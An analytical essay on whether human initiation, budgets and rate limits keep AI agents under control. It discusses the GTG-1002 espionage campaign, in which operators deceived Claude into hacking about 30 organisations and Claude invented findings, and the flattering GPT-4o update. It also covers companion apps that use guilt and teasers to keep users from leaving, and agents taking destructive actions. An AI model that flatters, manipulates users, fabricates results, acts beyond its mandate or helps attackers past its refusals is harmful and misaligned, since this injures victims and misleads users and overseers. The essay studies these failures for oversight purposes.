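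Anthropic's limit on input tokens also excludes text that the company has already processed and stored for reuse, which is most of the input in a long run. In Sumner's rewrite of Bun, only about 6 billion of the 78 billion input tokens would have counted towards such a limit.

### The weekly limits of 2025

Anthropic gives misuse and capacity as its reasons for rate limits. Capacity seems to have mattered more in July 2025, when the company announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted, it said that some people were running Claude Code continuously in the background and that one user on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model use. It also told subscribers in an email that such use was affecting capacity for everyone, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*.

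The limits took effect on 28 August 2025. They added two weekly caps, one for all models and another for Claude Opus 4, to an existing limit that reset every five hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025). Anthropic also mentioned account sharing as a reason and expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers.

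These limits were set to ration computers, never to keep a person in control of an agent. Anthropic told most subscribers to its largest plan to expect 240 to 480 hours of Claude Sonnet 4 a week. A week has 168 hours, so even the lower figure allows one agent to run day and night and a second to run for almost half the time. Anthropic later raised the weekly limits in Claude Code by 50 per cent from 13 May to 19 July 2026, as a promotion (Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026)). A company can relax such limits when it has more computers, whether or not its users have become better at supervising agents.

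### Converting a cap into work

To compare a time limit with a token limit, multiply the time by the model's speed. Suppose a model produces 50 tokens a second:

45 minutes × 60 seconds × 50 tokens per second = 135,000 tokens

Ten agents working for the same 45 minutes can produce 1.35 million. Actual output would be lower because agents spend part of their time waiting for commands to finish.

If 135,000 tokens are about 100,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need almost seven hours to read what one agent wrote in 45 minutes. Reading the output of all ten agents would take well over a full working week. Even a short time limit can therefore allow much more work than anyone will review.

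The same calculation shows how loose a rate limit can be. Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Fable 5 and 5.1 is 100,000 output tokens a minute. An agent producing 50 tokens a second uses 3,000 a minute, so a customer could keep 33 agents writing continuously without reaching the limit.

### How success depends on the token budget

A cap on tokens also limits what an agent can achieve. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with the security company Irregular, reports that in simulated cyberattacks each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

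AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is 25 times the budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points on average. Halving the budget would remove only about that much, and a provider that wanted to bring the model back down to 5 per cent would have to cut the budget from 50 million tokens to 2 million.

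A budget that small would interfere with a lot of ordinary work. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so Epoch's $300 cap would not have stopped any of them.

AISI also tests agents on a longer exercise, in which they try to take over a simulated company network. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to do this. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that models got further with larger budgets, and that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed. No model completed the exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The network had no active defenders and the agents were not penalized for setting off alarms, so these results don't show that the same budgets would be enough against a well-defended company.

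More tokens don't help on every task. On a healthcare benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten leading models plateaued in longer runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that after a certain point, making several separate attempts improved results more than extending one.

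This matters for caps on single runs because a user can get around them by starting more runs, and beyond that point separate runs are also the better use of the money. Someone or something then has to pick out the successful attempt. That is often difficult, but it was easy on the Erdős problems because Lean rejects every faulty proof.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

A cap of $300 will not buy the same amount of work next year:

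work within the cap = dollars × tokens per dollar × work per token

The second term rises if the price of tokens falls, and the third rises if models improve. AISI's measurements show roughly how fast the third has been rising, because AISI tests successive models with the same 2.5 million tokens per task. It reports their time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate, whereas METR uses 50 per cent.

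Estimates of that growth differ considerably. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's estimates of the horizon's doubling time as 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, doubling every 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and every 4.7 months by 5.9. Two models released after February did better than either trend predicted. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper. But the longest horizon estimates are based on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks.

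AISI expects cheaper tokens to make larger budgets affordable. If the price halved in a year and AISI's faster estimate held, a fixed sum of money would cover almost 12 times as much work. With the slower estimate and no change in price, it would cover 2.8 times as much. Both figures are rough, because being able to do longer tasks isn't quite the same as doing more work per token.

Newer models can also cost more. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so $300 bought about half as many. Astra still solved two problems within that budget, while Sol solved none.

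Estimates of what a mathematical result costs also vary widely. In an August statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said the tokens Astra needed to find ten new results would cost about $2,000 at Sol's prices. That is $200 per result, or around $400 at Astra's own prices. Epoch spent over $44,000 for each problem solved.

The problems weren't the same, and Epoch's agents had to write their proofs in Lean within the budget, whereas OpenAI's model did so afterwards. But most of the gap probably comes from the cost of failed attempts, since Epoch counted every attempt and OpenAI's figure appears to cover only the work that led to solutions. The successful attempts in Epoch's trial cost between $47 and $1,384, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim. The cost of a successful attempt is more useful for choosing a cap on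 a single run, while the total is more useful for estimating how much it costs to get results from AI.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch doesn't list what those solutions cost, so it isn't clear how much of the progress came from better models and how much from higher spending.

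### Cheap actions that do lasting damage

A cap on how much an agent does may not prevent harm, because the harm depends on which actions it takes. The 11 actions in Avilla's example, mostly web searches, were harmless and cost about a cent each. A command like the one that emptied Summer Yue's inbox could cost no more, so a budget large enough for useful work will nearly always be large enough for a destructive command too.

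A cap on model costs also doesn't cover what an agent spends elsewhere. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that designed psychology experiments, ran them online with 288 people and wrote up the results. A complete study took about 17 hours and cost around $114 on average, excluding some $4,500 in payments to participants. A $300 cap on the model would not have limited those payments. That would have required a separate cap on the account that paid the participants.

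Caps do help when the risk builds up with each action. Suppose that one action in 10,000 does serious damage and that an agent takes 60 actions an hour. The chance of at least one such action is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

where *n* is the number of actions. Over eight hours, or 480 actions, it comes to 4.7 per cent. With a limit of one hour it falls to 0.6 per cent. But if the user starts eight one-hour runs to finish the job, the chance goes back up to 4.7 per cent, unless she checks the results in between and catches whatever makes the agent dangerous.

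Besides setting a budget, Epoch ran its agents in containers without network access and checked their proofs in a separate container, so an agent could gain nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean. Epoch needed these barriers because its agents spent most of their money on problems they couldn't solve, much like many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Caps that renew themselves

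Many caps reset without anyone deciding to reset them. Docker's budget resets with each new session and whenever the software restarts, even if the agent resumes the same conversation. Anthropic's advisory token budget starts a new allowance when a person or an automated caller sends a message containing only "Continue.", although the countdown still includes earlier text that remains in the conversation.

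With automatic renewal, the total depends on how often the cap starts again:

total spending = cap per run × number of runs

OpenClaw's timer starts up to 48 runs a day. If each run had a cap of 50 cents, the agent could spend $24 a day, or $8,760 a year, without any run exceeding its cap. Similarly, a cap on each session would not have limited the total spent by Carlini's loop.

Anthropic's monthly cap limits this kind of accumulation, but it resets on the first of each month. A customer can also set a lower monthly limit for one part of its organisation. Both limits reset even if nobody has reviewed what the agents did.

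Avilla's budget does not refill on its own, so someone has to raise it before the agent can continue. If that is a person, she can read what the agent has done so far before deciding whether to give it more money. This restores some of the oversight lost during a long run, because she decides again whether to start the agent, with its earlier results in front of her. But she may also approve the increase without reading anything, as most Claude Code users did with permission prompts. For companies with many agents, Avilla also mentions that Anthropic could notify a supervisor program when a session reaches its cap, and the program would decide whether to raise it. The agent could then keep working for as long as that program kept raising the cap.

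## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign: when the person asking is the attacker

Budgets and stop commands help people who want their agents to stay within limits, but the hackers Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 wanted Claude Code to get as far as it could in breaking into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group's operators chose the targets themselves, whereas in the Hugging Face intrusion, agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

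### What Anthropic reported

The operators targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. In a report published on 13 November, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and people did the rest. In a summary for general readers published the same day, the company says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

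People chose the target, approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one example Anthropic gives, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times in each example go together, and the longest times do too, the operator worked 3 to 6 per cent as long as Claude did.

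At the busiest point, the attackers' software sent thousands of calls, often several a second. Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the figure the next day.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators lied about who they were and claimed to be testing their clients' defences. Anthropic eventually detected them because their activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks.

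Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, repeated the main points under oath in December. He appears to have said that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, but the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) is garbled where he describes the timing.

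### Doubts about the evidence

Investigators of a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attacking computers, so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Anthropic published none, so defenders could not use its report to check whether the group had attacked them too (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and described only off-the-shelf methods.

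Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. So some outsiders may have been able to check the account, though none of the critics could.

The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work is harder to assess. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted that outsiders didn't know how often people had to intervene or how reliable Claude's output was. Experts quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had played down the human role. Klein himself told CyberScoop that people built the software that directed Claude and that this was the hardest step, but the estimate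 leaves that labour out because it covers only tactical work.

Claude also made the operators' work harder. Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check what it told them. Murray suggests that such errors may explain why so few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

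Klein said the attribution to China rested partly on the group's infrastructure and targets. The group also worked roughly nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use a model whose American provider could watch it. She speculated that the hackers wanted to be noticed.

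Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that people seeking "regulatory capture" were playing him, as The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported. Anthropic does have policy interests here. In the same testimony, Graham called for government testing of AI models and for keeping advanced chips from China. Those interests are a reason to treat the company's percentages as publicly unverified estimates, but they are weak evidence that the campaign didn't happen.

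The exact percentage matters little for judging human initiation as a means of oversight. If the critics are right that people directed more of the attack than Anthropic claims, the case shows even more clearly how much harm people can do with an AI they direct.

### Why the attacker's control doesn't protect his victims

Requiring a person to start each run gives that person control over it. This protects others only to the extent that the person is willing to stop before harming them. An attacker intends the harm, so the requirement doesn't protect the victims. Karnofsky conceded in 2011 that a tool would be dangerous if used maliciously, and this is why the fourth of the six conditions is that the sender means no harm.

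The other conditions can't make up for an operator who doesn't want to stop. Suppose he types every request himself, allows Claude one small step at a time, reads each answer before he continues, decides for himself what to ask next, and leaves nothing running when he goes home. He can still steal a company's files, though it will take him longer and he will have hundreds of opportunities to stop.

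GTG-1002's operators met these conditions only in part, because their software sent most of the calls. But Claude did return to the operators at the important points. Klein said that Claude listed what it had found at a target, then waited for a person to review the list before testing for weaknesses. A false finding would waste the operators' time, so they had a better reason to read that list than most Claude Code users have to read a permission prompt, and careful review made the attack more effective.

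Default shutdown doesn't help the victim either. A chemical company under attack isn't the one sending the requests, so it can't stop the attack by withholding the next one. It can defend its own network, as Hugging Face did, or hope that the provider notices the attack.

### What the provider can do

The attackers could use Claude only by sending calls that Anthropic could record and refuse. A provider that hosts its own model can also check who its customers are, limit the rate of calls and ban accounts. Anthropic used several of these powers against GTG-1002, with mixed results.

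Refusal failed at first because Claude believed the operators' story. Records were more effective because Anthropic could use them to reconstruct the operation and warn organisations that might not have known of a break-in. Bans then ended the group's use of the accounts Anthropic had found. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the company banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, having found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations (Anthropic). However, someone whose account is banned can try to open another.

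Rate limits would have to be very tight to stop an operation like this one, which peaked at several calls a second. A limit of one call a second would have slowed the attackers, but also any customer running a few dozen agents on legitimate work.

The provider has all these powers because it hosts the model, and it has none of them over an open-weight model that the attacker runs on his own machine. A classifier can examine a call whether a timer or a person sent it, and closing an account blocks both kinds of call. Human initiation may even make an attacker harder to spot. Several calls a second for hours show that software is sending them, whereas someone who types each request by hand looks more like an ordinary customer.

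An attacker can also pretend to be someone else. A program usually identifies itself to a provider with an *API key*, a secret code tied to a customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several groups that used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. One French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

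In such a case, the provider's records show the wrong customer, and that customer pays for the attack. Checking the customer's identity when the account opens doesn't help, because the customer is genuine. Canceling the key cuts off both the thief and the legitimate business until the business gets a new key. Thieves also sell stolen keys to resellers, who switch to another key when one stops working.

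### Restricting who may ask

A provider can rely less on catching attackers by deciding beforehand who may use its most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic does this with its Claude Mythos models. According to Perez, its access programme, Project Glasswing, started in early April 2026 with roughly fifty partner organisations. Mythos 5 followed in June under a programme run with the US government, while the public got Fable 5, whose classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

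OpenAI has a similar arrangement. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. When OpenAI announced the model in September 2026, it said it planned to widen access and loosen these restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak is too new to show how well OpenAI can tell defenders from attackers.

Restricted access addresses the missing condition directly, because the provider tries to establish that the sender means no harm before it answers the first call. But a provider can vet an organisation more easily than everyone who works there, and anyone who stole the organisation's key would gain its access. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed.

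Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models in the nine months it reviewed. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few organisations could use Mythos, Fable was public for only about two of those months, and the company can count only the misuse it detects. The result also doesn't distinguish the effect of choosing users from that of the classifiers on Fable.

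Limiting the stronger model to partners also hurts people with good reasons to ask for its help. A hospital's security team that isn't a partner has to defend its network with the weaker model. So does a small company unknown to Anthropic, though it may need the help more than a large partner with its own experts.

### How much a beginner gains from answers alone

An attacker doesn't need an agent. He could ask a chatbot questions, read the answers and do everything else himself. The model would then be as passive as the one that converted the bread recipe, so other people's safety would depend on how much its answers help him.

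Governments and AI companies worry about this most in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. They paid 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work on five tasks over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Together, the tasks model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

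Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, the interval allows a rate with AI from 1.6 to 17 per cent.

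The range is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't support the claim that mid-2025 models gave beginners no help.

Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached each of 21 steps. In an analysis they chose after seeing the results, they also combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. That estimate had a range of 0.74 to 2.62, so it too allows for no benefit.

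The participants' own opinions were less favourable. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models became less convinced of their value over the weeks. On the task of choosing pieces of DNA, the models often gave answers that a beginner may not recognise as wrong.

Participants in the AI group each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over the 37 sessions that a typical participant attended. If one of them had wanted to make something dangerous, the difficulty of the laboratory work and any requests the models refused would have protected people, but the participant's decision to send each prompt would not have.

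Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Models have improved since, and a more skilled user might get more out of them. The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker by providing a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials.

Developers have since judged stronger models to be more dangerous, at least for people who already have resources. Anthropic concluded in its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, Anthropic announced that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and had tightened the restrictions in its latest models, according to WDBO. These are the company's own judgements, and they don't measure what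 a beginner can do in a laboratory. No one appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

### How far the need for an operator limits an attack

Human initiation limits the scale of the harm an attacker can do, even though it doesn't change his intentions. If he has to make a decision at every step, he has time to attack only so many targets.

The strength of this limit depends on how many decisions each target takes:

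targets per operator per day = working minutes per day ÷ (decisions per target × minutes per decision)

Suppose an operator works nine hours (540 minutes) a day. If a break-in takes 500 small steps and he spends a minute on each, he can manage about one target a day. If he instead makes five decisions of ten minutes each per target, close to what Anthropic reported for GTG-1002, he can manage almost eleven a day. With two such decisions per target, he can manage 27.

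GTG-1002 attacked only about 30 organisations, far below these numbers. Skilled people spent a lot of time building the software and checking Claude's false claims. Even so, Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, and thought the operators had been able to "scale themselves fairly dramatically".

By 2026 some of these remaining limits had weakened. Anthropic reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, and that anyone can now download software that does much of what the group had to build. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In one criminal operation, agents did nearly all the work, and the operator had to choose only the first target, a software company whose breach gave the attackers data from roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic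 picked these cases because they were unusual, so they are better evidence of what attackers can do with few decisions than of how often they do it.

The working hours of two groups show the change most clearly. GTG-1002 mostly worked nine to six and took weekends off, so its operators were active for about 45 of the 168 hours in a week. If Claude worked only while they did, it was idle for almost three-quarters of the time. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic investigated in 2026, two of whose members were undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations. It had thirteen agents collecting information on a schedule, and its search for new software flaws continued while its members were away. The members' own time limited only their hands-on hacking, which they kept to targets inside China.

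## GPT-4o from 2025 to 2026: answers that affect whether people ask again

Someone who chats with ChatGPT about a quarrel with her sister meets nearly all the conditions under which human initiation should work. She types each message herself, each one starts only a few seconds of computing, she reads the reply before she writes again, she means no harm, and nothing keeps running when she closes the app. The remaining condition is that the answers don't drive her later requests. This is hard to check from the outside, because she would still press send of her own accord even if the answers had changed what she wants. The best-documented case concerns GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users until August 2025. OpenAI made it more flattering, reversed the change, removed the model, brought it back and finally retired it.

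### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to flatter and agree with people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

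The change came from training, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the higher-scoring kind becomes more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI first tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April it had changed its mind. It edited the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

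Users' freedom not to ask did little to stop the flattering update. The people in the trial had liked the new version, and their approval got it released. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it watched that weekend, but it doesn't report that people stopped using ChatGPT. It also hadn't announced the update properly, because it expected the change to be subtle. Someone who opened the app on Saturday was deciding whether to ask based on answers from a different version. OpenAI could reverse the change within days because it hosted every copy and had an older version ready.

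### How approval can favour answers that bring people back

Suppose the model can either tell the woman that her sister sounds unfair or ask how the sister might see things. If 60 in 100 users give the first answer a thumbs-up and 50 in 100 the second, training on those ratings makes the first more common. If the first answer also makes people more likely to bring their next quarrel to ChatGPT instead of to a friend, the training will increase return visits too, even though it didn't reward them.

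A company can also reward return visits without fully intending to. OpenAI writes that its small trials compare versions partly on usage patterns. Choosing the version that people use more favours whatever brings them back, whether good advice or flattery. This can happen even if the model has no goals and doesn't predict that anyone will return. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who rate them instead of improving their answers, and training can produce that result through scoring alone.

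A simple model shows how much such an effect can add up to. Let *m* be the average number of further requests that each answer prompts. One request leads to *m* more, those lead to *m* × *m* more, and so on:

total requests = 1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m), if m is below 1

One request leads to a total of 2 requests if *m* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 20 if it is 0.95, so a small change in *m* matters far more when *m* is already high. At 1 or above, the total has no limit, although real people eventually stop asking.

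The model counts only requests that an answer caused, not those a person would have sent anyway, and it doesn't measure whether they helped her. A recipe that prompts a sensible question about oven temperature also raises *m*. As long as *m* stays below 1, each chain of requests dies out on its own. The person can end it sooner, but anyone who relies on her to do so depends on her wish to stop, which the answers may have weakened.

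### The removal in August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from the consumer version of ChatGPT, with no notice period. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes a user who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt their work.

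A day later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told users on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported the reversal on 11 August. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that by the next day all paying customers had the model by default and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

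Altman called the sudden removal a mistake. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reported that he also thought many people were using ChatGPT for therapy or coaching, even if they didn't call it that.

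OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from hundreds of millions of people at once, but it reversed that decision after a day. When Anthropic cut off Fable 5, a government order kept the model offline regardless of what customers wanted, whereas OpenAI had only its own judgement to weigh against its customers' wishes. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions because GPT-4o was gone, using their power to stop asking in support of the model. If usage decides how long a model stays available, a model whose answers bring people back is harder to retire, whether they return for good reasons or bad.

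An abrupt removal can also hurt the people a provider is most worried about. OpenAI had acknowledged a week earlier that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison relays, saw an ethical complication because ChatGPT should be more careful with personal advice, but someone already relying on it for such advice could experience a sudden withdrawal as a real loss.

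### The retirement in 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1 per cent of even half that number is 350,000 people. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so the share among people who could choose it was presumably higher.

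Still, most people had stopped using GPT-4o without any campaign to persuade them, because OpenAI had changed the default and they used the model the app gave them. They seem to have been in the habit of using ChatGPT more than any particular model, so a provider can end a model's use more gently by changing the default than by suddenly cutting off access.

A minority of users minded GPT-4o's retirement a great deal. Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* describes an invitation-only forum with thousands of members and quotes one user saying of GPT-4o, "He was part of my routine, my peace, my emotional balance." By then, the model figured in several lawsuits, some alleging wrongful death. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that others tried to build their own versions before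 the deadline.

The rest of the retirement went slowly. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Outside developers could still call it from their own programs. OpenAI scheduled the oldest version to shut down on 23 October, and its list of retirements gives 14 January 2027 for the two main text versions that remain (OpenAI). Withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT and developers will have taken eleven months, compared with about nine hours for Fable 5.

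In October some users were still campaigning to save GPT-4o. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that a long-standing supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the finished model's weights under a suitable licence, without the training data or methods. If OpenAI agreed, it could never again stop GPT-4o by refusing calls. A provider can lose control of a model that doesn't copy itself if enough people want to copy it.

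Some of what those users liked has survived. OpenAI says that their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality, and that users can now adjust a model's warmth and enthusiasm. This may simply be good service, but it also means that retiring GPT-4o didn't end the influence of its answers on later models.

### What companion apps reply when people say goodbye

Someone who says goodbye to a chatbot is trying to stop it by no longer asking it for replies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how apps that sell friendship or romance with a chatbot respond to goodbyes. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then announce that it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six apps.

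On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used at least one tactic that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none in 200 replies, so a companion built on a language model doesn't have to produce them. The audit can't show whether the other companies designed the manipulative replies or whether the replies emerged from training and user-written characters.

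To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six randomly assigned replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
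| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| A complaint about an unanswered question | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm, in words | 1.59 | 63 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

In the simple model, the plain goodbye corresponds to an *m* of about 0.19, since 1/(1 − 0.19) is 1.23, the number of messages counting the farewell and those that followed. Adding one sentence that hinted at one more thing raised *m* to about 0.78.

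Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in 75.4 per cent of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

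The effect lasted under 100 seconds on average. Participants had to say goodbye because their time was up, rather than because they had somewhere to be. The experiment measured how long they stayed but not whether they came back the next day. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A company that watches its long-term figures may therefore stop using the arm-grabbing. It has less reason to stop using the hint, which held people longest and drew almost no complaints.

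General-purpose chatbots have used milder versions of that hint. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October 2025 it had added a section to its published rules for model behaviour that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance. A provider can evidently choose to lower *m*, although OpenAI's notes don't include figures for how much either change affected use.

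### Flattery, trust and the wish to return

Flattery can affect a user's next request long after a conversation has ended. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common it is. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but on average the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases.

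In one experiment, 800 people each spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own life with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher. A separate experiment, in which 804 people read about an invented conflict, found the same increases in rated quality and likelihood of reuse.

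If a 13 per cent higher rating meant a 13 per cent higher *m*, an *m* of 0.8 would become 0.904, and one request would lead to about 10 in total instead of 5. The study doesn't establish that, because it measured what people said they intended to do and not whether they came back. The comparison also overstates the appeal of flattery itself, because the other chatbot was instructed to find the person's conduct morally unacceptable. Some participants may have preferred the flattering chatbot only because the other one scolded them. A neutral chatbot would have made a fairer comparison.

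Participants called the flattering version objective and fair about as often as they did the critical one, which is more worrying for oversight. A person who reads every answer carefully can still miss the flattery, because no single reply contains an obvious error.

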